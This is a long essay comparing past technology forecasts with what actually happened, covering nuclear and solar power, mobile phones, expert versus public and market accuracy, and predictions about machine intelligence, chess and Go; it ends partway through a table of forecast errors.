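In 1974 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, predicted 4,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by the end of the century. According to edie's *Nuclear power no longer competitive*, the world had 343 gigawatts in the late 1990s, less than a tenth of the forecast. Around 1980 the IAEA lowered its forecast for 2000 to between 1,030 and 1,650 gigawatts, which was still roughly three to five times too high.

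Some of that error came from overestimating demand for energy in general. American models from the early 1970s greatly overestimated how much energy the country would use in 2000, and lower demand meant less need for new power stations of any kind. But nuclear power also had its own problems. According to an early article in the IAEA's bulletin, other energy forecasts had agreed well with experience, while the outlook for nuclear power had become "a function of the optimism of the forecaster" and of the date. The article listed construction problems, constant design changes, difficulties with finance and regulation, and public opposition as causes. American utilities ordered 259 reactors between 1955 and 2020 but never had more than 112 running at once, according to Lovins (2022), a long-standing critic of nuclear power.

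Forecasters continued to underestimate the cost of nuclear power. Gambhir, Green and colleagues (2021), in *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?*, compared actual costs over the previous decade with three kinds of forecast: expert surveys, engineers' estimates and extensions of past trends. Nuclear costs rose faster than predicted by any of the three methods. The surveyed experts were told to assume a "favorable" regulatory environment, which will have made their answers more optimistic.

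After the disappointments of the 1970s and 1980s, some forecasters became too pessimistic about nuclear power. The Worldwatch Institute, an environmental research group, expected nuclear capacity to begin a lasting decline by 2002. In 2000, the International Energy Agency projected 323 gigawatts for 2020, according to World Nuclear Association's *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power*. The world had 370 gigawatts at the end of 2006 and 377 at the end of 2024.

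By 2007 the IAEA was again forecasting growth, to between 447 and 679 gigawatts by 2030 (*Nuclear power worldwide*, 2007). Even the low figure now looks hard to reach. Foro Nuclear's *IAEA increases its nuclear growth projections* reports that reactors totaling about 64 gigawatts were under construction at the end of 2024. If builders finished all of them by 2030 and no operating reactor closed, total capacity would be about 441 gigawatts. Reaching 447 would also require restarting suspended reactors or building new ones very quickly. The IAEA's latest low projection is 561 gigawatts by 2050.

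Fusion has been a clearer disappointment, though there are fewer numerical forecasts to check. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, who presided over the first UN conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion for energy within two decades. More than fifty years after that deadline, no commercial fusion power station exists. *Can nuclear energy contribute to the energy transition?* expects fusion plants to cost more per kilowatt than fission plants, but this can't yet be checked against experience.

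### Mobile phones and products that failed

The best-known underestimate of a consumer technology is a forecast that the United States would have 900,000 mobile phone subscribers by 2000. Accounts differ over who made it. The newsletter So What? attributes it to the consultancy McKinsey, and Sisodia, a business professor, attributes it to AT&T's Bell Labs. The most specific account, WINLAB's *McCaw/AT&T History*, traces it to figures that AT&T filed with the US communications regulator. McCaw, a small cable television company, came across the figures in 1981 and went into the mobile business, which became its best source of revenue.

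American companies began selling mobile service in October 1983 and had a million subscribers less than four years later. After 15 years they had more than 60 million, according to RCR Wireless. Like AT&T, the marketing director of another telephone company had expected far fewer, predicting early in 1984 that there would be just over two million by the end of the century. That forecast seemed boastful at the time, according to RCR Wireless.

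Forecasters kept underestimating the market for mobile phones even after the phones had become a success. *A finger in the airwaves?*, a mid-1990s paper by Kelly, an analyst at the International Telecommunication Union, found that equipment makers, network operators and consultancies had consistently made this error over the previous decade. In 1991 or 1992, for example, a consultancy forecast that the new GSM digital standard would have 1.9 million European subscribers by 1995. It had more than seven million by the middle of that year. Kelly chose the examples to show how wrong forecasts had been, so they can't give a base rate, but a striking number of different organisations erred in the same direction.

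Other consumer forecasts have more often been too high. In *Megamistakes* (1989), the marketing scholar Steven Schnaars reviewed forecasts of growing markets in the American business press and found that most had been too optimistic. His method favours that result, because magazines write about products that somebody expects to sell well. A low estimate in a regulatory filing, like AT&T's, would be unlikely to appear among them.

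The table lists some of the forecasts in this section by how far ahead they looked.

| Forecast quantity | Forecaster and date | Years ahead | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European GSM subscribers, 1995 | Consultancy, 1991/92 | 3–4 | 1.9 million | Over 7 million | Too low |
| New solar worldwide, 2024 | Wood Mackenzie, 2019 | 5 | 120–125 GW | 593 GW | Too low |
| US solar capacity, 2016 | Energy Information Administration, 2006 | 10 | 0.8 GW | About 37 GW | Too low |
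| US mobile subscribers, 2000 | AT&T, by 1981 | About 20 | 0.9 million | Over 60 million by 1998 | Too low |
| World solar capacity, 2020 | IEA, 2000 | 20 | 18 GW | About 135 GW added in 2020 alone | Too low |
| World nuclear capacity, 2020 | IEA, 2000 | 20 | 323 GW | 370 GW in 2006, 377 GW in 2024 | Too low |
| World nuclear capacity, 2000 | IAEA, about 1980 | About 20 | 1,030–1,650 GW | 343 GW in the late 1990s | Too high |
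| World nuclear capacity, 2000 | IAEA, 1974 | 26 | 4,500 GW | 343 GW in the late 1990s | Too high |

### Amara's law and the hype cycle

Amara's law holds that people expect too much of a technology in the short run and too little in the long run. It is named after Roy Amara, a longtime president of the Institute for the Future, a Californian forecasting organisation. The forecasts in the table, which run from short horizons to long ones, don't follow the law's pattern. Forecasters underestimated solar power and mobile phones over four years and over twenty, and they overestimated nuclear power over a quarter of a century. In these cases the direction of the error depended more on the technology than on the length of the forecast.

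Eight forecasts can't refute a general tendency, especially when several of them are well known for being wrong. A defender of the law could also reply that it concerns a technology's effect on society, or that the long run for nuclear power isn't over yet, though the second reply could always be made because the law sets no length for the short run. The law probably seems truer than it is because people tend to quote it about technologies, such as the internet, that disappointed investors at first and then succeeded. They rarely mention technologies that disappointed people and then disappeared, which were overestimated in the long run too.

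Gartner, a consultancy, has published its "hype cycle" since the 1990s. The curve shows expectations of a new technology climbing to a peak, collapsing, and then recovering as people find real uses for it. Each year Gartner places dozens of technologies along the curve. The investor Michael Mullany tracked them from chart to chart in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) and found that few had moved through the stages in order. Many appeared on only one chart. The curve may describe the history of some technologies quite well, but it gives little reason to expect that a technology will recover after expectations collapse.

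### Small machines and large projects

Solar panels and mobile phones, the technologies that forecasters underestimated most, are small products that factories make by the million. Nuclear reactors are large, and companies build them a few at a time on site. Gambhir and colleagues cite several studies that found that costs fell faster for technologies that are small, simple or easy to standardise. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) explains that subsidies created early demand for solar panels, manufacturers learned to make them more cheaply as production grew, and lower prices then increased demand further. In France, by contrast, nuclear power became more expensive per kilowatt over 20 years of expansion.

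Large projects also tend to exceed their budgets. *Radical transformation pathway towards sustainable electricity via evolutionary steps* quotes average cost overruns of 117 per cent for nuclear reactors and 71 per cent for hydroelectric dams, compared with 8 per cent for wind farms and 1 per cent for solar plants. A forecaster who relies on planned costs will therefore usually be too optimistic about reactors, but will make little error with solar plants.

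Forecasters don't always underestimate technologies that are getting cheaper. Computers were getting steadily cheaper in 1967, and most of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computing came true. Solar panels had also been getting cheaper for decades, but the energy agencies expected growth in installations to level off. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* suggests that small technologies are hard to forecast partly because their spread depends on many things besides the technology itself, and these differ between countries.

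The pattern has clear exceptions. Offshore wind farms are enormous projects built at sea, but their costs fell much faster than forecasters expected. The price of solar panels rose in the mid-2000s because manufacturers could not get enough silicon, so even a small, mass-produced technology can disappoint in the short run. Medicine and biology don't fit the pattern neatly either, since the experts in the Japanese surveys were too hopeful about cancer treatment but too cautious about cloning.

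There is some evidence that this pattern helps with forecasts, although such patterns are easy to find once the outcomes are known. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts how complex a technology's parts were and how much each project had to customise them, instead of asking about future costs. They used the record of other technologies to convert the answers into cost forecasts. For solar panels, onshore wind and plants that concentrate sunlight to make heat, the forecast ranges overlapped with 83 to 100 per cent of the actual costs. However, the researchers tested the method on costs that were already known, and overlap is weak evidence if the ranges are wide.

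## Do experts judge new technologies better than lay people?

Sievert and colleagues' method depends on the assumption that people who work on a technology understand how it is built better than they understand its future. Separating three comparisons helps to test that assumption: specialists with the public, leading specialists with experts who work further from the field, and individuals with the average of a crowd. A specialist could easily predict better than the public and still predict worse than an expert who works further from the field.

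### Specialists and the public

A fair comparison requires asking both groups the same questions and checking their answers against the outcome. Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, asked 127 professional economists and a representative sample of 6,200 German households to predict the results of an experiment on education policy. The economists were far more accurate. Members of the public who made more effort or reasoned in a structured way did better, but still fell well short of the economists. However, economists can draw on many earlier experiments of this kind, while someone forecasting a new technology 25 years ahead has much less to go on.

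Recent contests on AI have put the same questions to experts, superforecasters and the public, but most comparisons of technology forecasts are much looser. *Prediction vs reality*, by the market-research company GWI, reports that groups of experts and chief executives did terribly at predicting 2025, while Americans polled by Gallup in 1998 were among the most successful forecasters. But the Gallup respondents only had to answer questions that somebody else had chosen. GWI also found that predictions from the 1990s did better than average and that a set from 2020 got nothing right. Forecasters surely knew more about 2025 in 2020 than in the 1990s, so GWI's scores probably reflect the difficulty of the predictions more than the skill of the forecasters.

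The same problem affects the record of informed amateurs. HN Predictions' *The Ledger* grades forecasts by users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and finds that 41 per cent of 5,807 came true cleanly. That is close to the success rates of some professional long-range forecasts, but the professionals were forecasting decades ahead, while the amateurs' successes include a stock market listing that one user predicted a week before it happened.

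### What the public expected of 2025 and 2050

Polls can at least show whether the public overestimated or underestimated new technologies. In 1998, Gallup and USA Today telephoned 1,055 Americans and asked them to predict what would happen by 2025. CNN's *Americans in 1998 tried to predict 2025. Here's what they got right* (2025) calls some of the answers "surprisingly prescient", but the examples it gives (a Black president, legal gay marriage and a deadly new disease) are not technologies. The table scores the answers about technology and medicine, using the percentages that Gallup's Evans and Saad give in *Futurecasting 2025 Had Mixed Results*.

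| Prediction for 2025 | Share who expected it | Outcome | Majority's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People routinely live to 100 | 61% | No | Overestimate |
| A cure for AIDS | 60% | Good treatment, but no general cure | Overestimate |
| A cure for cancer | 59% | Better treatment, but no general cure | Overestimate |
| Online shopping replaces physical stores | 56% | Online shopping is common, but stores survive | Overestimate |
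| Widespread remote work | 52% | Common, but most people still travel to work | Depends on "widespread" |
| Mass transport largely replaces cars | 38% | No | None |
| Ordinary Americans travel in space | 29% | No | None |

A majority was clearly wrong about four items, three of them concerning medicine, and overestimated the technology each time. Without remote work, the average respondent was right about at most half of the remaining six items, no better than a coin toss. The online shopping forecast was right about what the technology could do, since Americans can buy almost anything online, but wrong about how completely people would change their habits.

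The choice of questions made overestimates more likely. Gallup could have found an underestimate only by asking about a technology that most people doubted and that then arrived, and the table has no such item. The poll therefore can't show whether the public would have dismissed the smartphone.

In April 2010, the Pew Research Center asked 1,546 American adults about life in 2050. Its report, *Life in 2050* (2010), found that 81 per cent expected computers to converse like humans by then. Chatbots can already do this, about 25 years before 2050, so most respondents were right. But the question did not ask when before 2050 they expected it, and many may have been thinking of the 2040s.

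Most of the other forecasts cannot be checked yet. In 2010, 71 per cent of Americans expected a cure for cancer by 2050, 63 per cent expected astronauts to land on Mars, and 74 per cent expected most energy to come from sources other than coal, oil and gas. The shares expecting a cancer cure and a Mars landing had fallen by 10 and 13 points since 1999. NASA had just changed its plans for human spaceflight, which may explain some of the fall for Mars. But Americans had also become gloomier about the economy, schools and their own lives, so their answers about technology may partly reflect the general mood after a recession.

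College graduates were more doubtful than others about two of the technologies. Fifty per cent of people who had never attended college expected brain scans to reveal people's thoughts, compared with 31 per cent of graduates. Graduates were also ten points less hopeful about Mars than people without degrees. No one will know for years whether their doubts were justified.

### Leading specialists and their colleagues

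General education may make people more doubtful about technology, but specialists tend to be more hopeful about their own field. The best evidence comes from two Delphi surveys, one in Germany in 1993 and one in Austria. According to *Review and Analysis of National Foresight* (2003), the Austrian exercise ran from 1996 to 1998 and aimed to identify research areas in which the country was strong and could remain so. It had two parts, one on technology and one on society and culture, each divided into seven fields. About 250 experts sat on the panels, and the standard time horizon was 15 years.

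Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, found that the higher experts rated their own knowledge, the more optimistic they were. Among those with the top rating, people in business were more optimistic than people in universities or public administration. This correlation doesn't show how many years to add to a specialist's forecast to correct for the optimism.

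Tichy attributes the experts' optimism to their involvement in their fields and their tendency to underestimate how hard it is to turn an idea into a product and get people to adopt it. The second explanation fits the surprising finding that the optimism was strongest for the least pioneering innovations and for changes in how people organise their work. These may pose few technical problems, and the main difficulty may be persuading people to change, which technical specialists know less about.

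People may also be optimistic before they become experts. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect rapid progress in AI are more likely to make a career of it, so surveys of the field underrepresent those who expected less. It guessed that this bias made AI researchers' forecasts decades too early. That is hard to believe after the recent progress in AI, but the same bias could occur in any field. Self-ratings add a further complication, since confident people may both rate their knowledge highly and expect things to go well. Tichy nevertheless considers self-ratings a suitable way to choose experts.

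Tichy's title calls this "over-optimism", but in 2002 it was too early to know. The Austrian survey looked 15 years ahead from the late 1990s, so most of its forecasts had not come due. The results show that leading specialists were more optimistic than their colleagues, not that they were less accurate. The Japanese surveys suggest that they probably were less accurate, because most forecasts in those surveys had not fully come true 20 years later. But extra optimism can make forecasts more accurate when the rest of the panel is too cautious, as in the 2015 survey on wind power, where the more optimistic experts came closer to the truth.

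The best-known evidence against experts measures the accuracy of their forecasts, but those forecasts weren't about technology. In the 1980s Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed about how the Cold War was going and what would happen next, as Harford recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026). Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting experts' forecasts and reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing. Specialists were no more accurate on their own subject than experts from other fields, but students who had read only a short briefing did worse than both.

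Tetlock asked experts about politics and economics. He did not ask them whether a machine would work, which an engineer can often calculate or test. How quickly governments will approve a technology and customers will buy it is much more like the questions he did ask. His results are therefore a better reason to distrust experts' forecasts of adoption than their judgment of what is technically possible.

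Lack of feedback probably makes both kinds of forecast worse. *Overconfident Pessimism* argues that weather forecasters are much more accurate than most experts because they find out every week whether they were right. An engineer who makes 15-year forecasts will see the results of only the first few before retiring.

### Crowds and markets

The average of many forecasts can be more accurate than most of the individual ones, because errors in opposite directions cancel. In October 2026 Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University published a test of collective forecasts in the journal PNAS, analysing 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. The first three are prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that pays a dollar and costs 70 cents implies a probability of about 70 per cent. On Metaculus, users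 state their probabilities directly.

The forecasts were very well calibrated overall, according to the abstract that Tabarrok (2026) quotes in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*. An earlier version of the paper, *The knowability of the future*, adds that calibration was already good early on, when information was scarce. Forecasts became more accurate as the event approached, mainly because people got better at distinguishing what would happen from what would not.

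The platforms were well calibrated across a million forecasts, but not on every subject. They gave too high a probability to events involving technology, military conflict and international relations, and too low a probability to events involving elections, as NEWSru.co.il reports in *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026). On technology, these crowds made the same kind of error as the people Gallup polled in 1998. But the data cover only ten years, so we can't tell from them how a crowd would do on forecasts for 20 or 30 years ahead. Ahart (2026), in *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*, reports that researchers also doubt the accuracy of markets on scientific questions.

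Accurate markets don't prove that ordinary people forecast well, either. Direct Message News' *Yale study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts* (2026) reports that about 3 per cent of traders produced the market's accuracy, while the majority paid for it with their losses. Unlike a poll, which counts everyone equally, a market lets people who think they know better bet more and rewards them if they are right, so its price doesn't measure the public's average opinion.

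Averaging can also fail when the crowd is made up of experts. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) compared expert panels' estimates with known outcomes and found that a few of the errors were enormous. Suppose nine engineers estimate that a part will cost $1 and a tenth says $100. The average is $10.90, far from what nine of the ten think. Using the median avoids this problem, but it doesn't help if the whole panel errs in the same direction. Cooke found that agreement among experts did not predict how well their panel would perform. Specialists who all work on the same technology could therefore agree closely and still be much too hopeful.

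### What specialists know

People outside a field often lack a sense of what is feasible. In a 2014 Pew poll reproduced in HispanicAd's *U.S. Views of Technology and the Future*, 51 per cent of Americans expected that within 50 years computers would make art indistinguishable from human art, and 39 per cent expected that scientists would be able to teleport objects. Computers were able to make such art within about a decade, while physicists still know of no practical way to teleport an everyday object. The public gave the two ideas fairly similar chances, although a computer scientist or a physicist would have had good reason to treat them very differently.

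Specialists can be wrong about feasibility too, especially when a discovery changes what is possible, as fission did. But Rutherford was right about the accelerator he was discussing, and people who knew the economics of electricity rejected "too cheap to meter" at once. Specialists' knowledge was most useful on questions about machines and costs they already understood.

Being close to a field can also distort a specialist's judgment, sometimes towards pessimism. AT&T knew more about telephones than almost anyone, but it badly underestimated the demand for mobile phones. Its fixed-line business may have made it harder to imagine that people would want something else, though one forecast isn't enough to establish the reason.

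Tichy recommends that panels include experts with different employers and different levels and types of knowledge. For a forecast of fusion power, that would mean asking physicists whether a reactor design is likely to work and power companies whether they would buy the reactor at the expected price.

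## How did predictions about machine intelligence from 1950 to 2016 turn out?

Researchers began using the name "artificial intelligence" (AI) around the time of a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. Within a few years, several of the field's founders had publicly predicted when machines would match people. They knew the subject as well as anyone, but the dates they gave were decades too early. Some of the best-known doubters underestimated machines, especially at the board games chess and Go.

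### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes of questions. To meet that standard, a machine has to fool at least 30 per cent of interrogators.

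In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that the language model GPT-4, given the best of several sets of instructions, passed as human in 49.7 per cent of games. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, passed in only 20 per cent, so machines probably did not reach Turing's standard much before 2023. In a controlled repeat, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), GPT-4 was judged human 54 per cent of the time, and real people 67 per cent.

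Two other studies had participants judge one partner at a time. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) had interrogators question a person and a machine together, as Turing proposed, and they picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time. Turing's forecast for 2000 was therefore 23 to 25 years too early, depending on which trial counts. He also expected a computer with about a billion binary digits of storage, or 125 megabytes, to be enough. One of the models that met his standard in 2025 has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which would need more than 400 times that space even at one binary digit each. His standard is fairly low, since ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, fooled 22 or 23 per cent of interrogators in these trials.

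Turing made a very different forecast on BBC radio in 1952, when he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot therefore calls it a myth that he expected a machine to pass around the start of this century. But he did forecast that in his 1950 paper, for a short test with an average interrogator. If five minutes of free conversation counts as the test he discussed in 1952, his radio forecast was at least 27 years too pessimistic, though he may have had a much longer examination in mind.

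### Four predictions for 1967

In November 1957 Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers that the world now had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". The talk was joint work with Allen Newell, with whom he had written a program that found proofs in logic. Published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), it predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it, would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem", and would write music that critics accepted as having "considerable aesthetic value". It also predicted that within the same period most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about programs.

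The first prediction came true in 1997, about 30 years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, notes that the match was not for the official title, though most people regarded Kasparov as the best human player. The closest equivalent Sullivan found to the predicted theorem was a 1996 proof by a program at Argonne National Laboratory, which settled a problem that Herbert Robbins had posed in the 1930s. By that measure, the second prediction would have come true 29 years late. But the program did not think of the theorem itself, so a stricter reading would give a later date and a larger error.

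The other two predictions, about music and psychology, are harder to score. In the talk, as quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), Simon said that a computer in Illinois was already composing music that a competent judge had found aesthetically interesting. Whether critics accepted such music by 1967 depends on which critics are counted. Computer models did become influential in psychology, but they did not make up most of its theories within ten years.

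Simon never regretted the predictions. In *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), an email exchange with a computer scientist, he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. By then computers had beaten Kasparov and proved Robbins's conjecture, so he could fairly claim to have been right about what machines would do, although it took them four times as long as he had predicted. A *Letter to the Editor* responding to the talk in the same journal had advised forecasters: "Never make negative predictions." This was good advice, because people may forgive a missed deadline once the event has happened.

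### Machines as intelligent as people

Simon's most quoted forecast was that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), in a history of AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, traces it to 1960, though people often date it to 1965. Using the 1960 date, the forecast was due in 1980. Machines still can't do every kind of human work in 2026, so it was off by at least 46 years.

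Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant machines as capable as people in every way. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in work on rough ground, in some kinds of problem solving and in face-to-face service. But comparative advantage concerns who would do which job, and people can keep it even in work that machines do better, provided that the machines' lead is larger in other work. The passage shows that Simon expected a mild effect on employment, but it does little to qualify his forecast of what machines would be technically able to do.

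Marvin Minsky, another founder, said in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He was 33 then and died in 2016, before it happened. In 1967 he dropped the "may" and wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is 30 years, the deadline was 1997. The prediction was off by about 29 years if today's AI systems meet that description, and by more if they don't.

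I. J. Good, a mathematician and former wartime codebreaker, gave several forecasts, which changed over time. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which meant between about 1972 and 1989. This guess assumed that people would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he predicted that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses every human intellectual activity, in 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1962 and 1970, his estimate of the remaining time grew from 16 years to 24. The 1978 forecast is already at least 48 years too early.

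The most extreme forecast of the period may not be genuine. In November 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with the reporter, Brad Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Muehlhauser also found errors in the article. Darrach called Turing "Ronald" and wrote that a robot, Shakey, could explore the moon for months on its own, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

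Minsky's later account of his views is uncertain too. He remembered agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years, but the earliest record of this that Muehlhauser could find dates from 1981. The *Life* quotation shouldn't be counted as a failed forecast, but the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous online list, includes it without mentioning the dispute.

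### How widespread the optimism was

Muehlhauser concludes that the hype from 1956 to 1973 was real but that people often exaggerate it. Most early publications on AI gave no timetable, and researchers with doubts had less reason to write about the subject. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and attended the Dartmouth workshop, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. He thought tasks such as recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of computer, in which large groups of components worked together and no single component had a simple job. Neural networks, which fit this description fairly well, eventually succeeded at both tasks.

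In a 1961 discussion, Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs, who said he was no expert on computers, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it. McCarthy had already told Pierce that his general picture was "almost completely false", and Pierce replied that he was not at all converted.

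The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a more detailed sceptical case in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. AI researchers mostly ignored the report or misrepresented it. Muehlhauser expected it to be weak but concluded that Dreyfus had been largely right about the methods of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons. But Muehlhauser chose Shannon, Pierce and Dreyfus already knowing that progress had been slow, so their success is weak evidence of how often sceptics are right.

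A survey avoids that problem because the organisers choose the respondents before anyone knows the outcome. In 1972 Donald Michie, who ran a machine intelligence department at Edinburgh, asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent said more than 50. On a strict reading of "adult human level", the first two groups were too optimistic, because computers had not reached it by 2022. The largest group expected it to take longer, so the founders' published forecasts give a misleading impression of what their colleagues believed.

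Dated forecasts of human-level machines then almost stopped for about two decades, so the joke that AI has always been twenty years away doesn't fit this period. The collection Muehlhauser examined includes only three published between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. Both men extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it would match an estimate of the brain's. Companies spent heavily on AI in the 1980s, but mainly on "expert systems", programs that copied a specialist's decisions on one narrow task. One of them was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. In 1984, near the height of the boom, senior researchers who remembered the earlier disappointment coined the phrase "AI winter" to warn that it could happen again.

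### Ninety-five predictions

The joke has some statistical support. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had gathered from literature published since 1950. They kept the 95 with a timeline for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the median of a group of experts' forecasts. He did not adjust the dates of predictions about partial or superintelligent AI.

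Armstrong and Sotala reported that 21 of 62 expert forecasts (34 per cent) and 13 of 33 non-expert forecasts (39 per cent) predicted that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years. The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern. One explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make forecasters' work seem important, but far enough away that a failed prediction won't embarrass them during their career. Only 12 of 55 forecasts predicted AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the data didn't support a rival theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying.

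Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' forecasts looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this finding came from a misread spreadsheet, and both men agreed. The column they took to identify experts recorded how each forecaster had reached a date, and one of its categories was "expert authority". As a result, Good, Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil were among those counted as both experts and non-experts, and Darrach, the *Life* reporter, was counted as an expert. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still repeats the mistaken finding.

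Armstrong then sorted the forecasters again by occupation. Among researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, 54 per cent of forecasts fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent for other AI researchers and 13 per cent for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. For forecasts made since 2000, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives median dates of 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for the last group. Tichy likewise found in Austria that the experts closest to a technology were the most hopeful about it. But the last group had only six members, and none of the three median dates has arrived.

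The collection has other weaknesses. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and entries that weren't about general AI, and added some missing forecasts, which left 65 in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. By Muehlhauser's count, 46 of these came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. Public statements also tended to give dates about a decade earlier than surveys of similar people, presumably because people with exciting views are keener to announce them. All six forecasts from before 1980 gave a time shorter than the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6 per cent of the time. So even in a collection that favours optimists, the field's founders were probably more optimistic than later forecasters.

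Although forecasts tend to cluster at about twenty years ahead, the later ones may turn out to be nearly right, even if the forecasters had poor reasons for their dates. A prediction of twenty years was badly mistaken in 1960, but in 2010 it meant 2030, which was also the median date in Armstrong and Sotala's collection. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that prediction markets and models based on computing power now give central estimates in the 2030s.

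### Chess

Predictions about chess are easier to score than predictions about human-level intelligence, because people agree on who won a game but not on when human-level intelligence has arrived. Many of the field's founders also thought chess would settle the question of human-level intelligence, since a machine that played it well would have, in the words of a 1983 book that Muehlhauser quotes, "penetrated to the core of human intellectual behavior".

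Some chess players thought Simon's ten-year forecast absurd from the start. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes one who remembered reading about the program behind the forecast and laughing, "because I knew too much about chess". Dreyfus also doubted the programs, but he gave no date, so any error can't be measured in years. Whether he was right depends on how one reads him. Muehlhauser points out that Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the day. Deep Blue refuted the broader claim for chess, but the claim about the methods of the day held up well for decades.

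In August 1968, after losing a game to the Scottish chess champion David Levy at a conference party in Edinburgh, McCarthy said that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) recounts that Levy offered to bet £500 that it wouldn't, and that Michie took half of the bet. For most of the decade no program was good enough to be worth a formal match. In 1978 Levy played CHESS 4.7, which ran on a large mainframe, in Toronto. He won the match and the bet, with two wins, a draw and a loss, according to Chess Programming Wiki.

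Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* dates the first wins by programs against some of the top human players to the late 1980s, so McCarthy and Michie were about ten years too early. Simon and Newell had been 30 years too early. McCarthy and Michie came closer partly because their target was easier, since Levy was an international master and not the world champion. But they also had another decade of chess programs to look at, and their forecast covered the same ten-year span. Levy was right, though he had bet only that machines would not succeed by a certain date.

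Douglas Hofstadter went further in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, guessing that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a machine that good would need general intelligence and might prefer to talk about something else. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the best human player 18 years later. Hofstadter had set no deadline, so the 18 years are how long his guess lasted, not the size of his error. He and the early enthusiasts made a similar mistake in thinking that first-rate chess required something like a human mind. The enthusiasts inferred that such a mind was coming soon, while Hofstadter inferred that first-rate chess programs were far off.

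### Go

After Deep Blue's victory, doubters could point to Go, which has far more possible moves at each turn than chess. There are fewer forecasts about Go, and most circulate as remarks quoted after the event, so their exact wording may not be accurate. In the best-known one, from 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at the game. By 2014 and 2015, when programs already played strongly, the usual estimate was about another ten years. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in March 2016.

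The table gives the errors for forecasts with dates clear enough to score. A minus sign means the forecaster expected the event too soon.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Happened | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing: machine fools 30% of interrogators | 1950 | About 2000 | 2023–25 | −23 to −25 |
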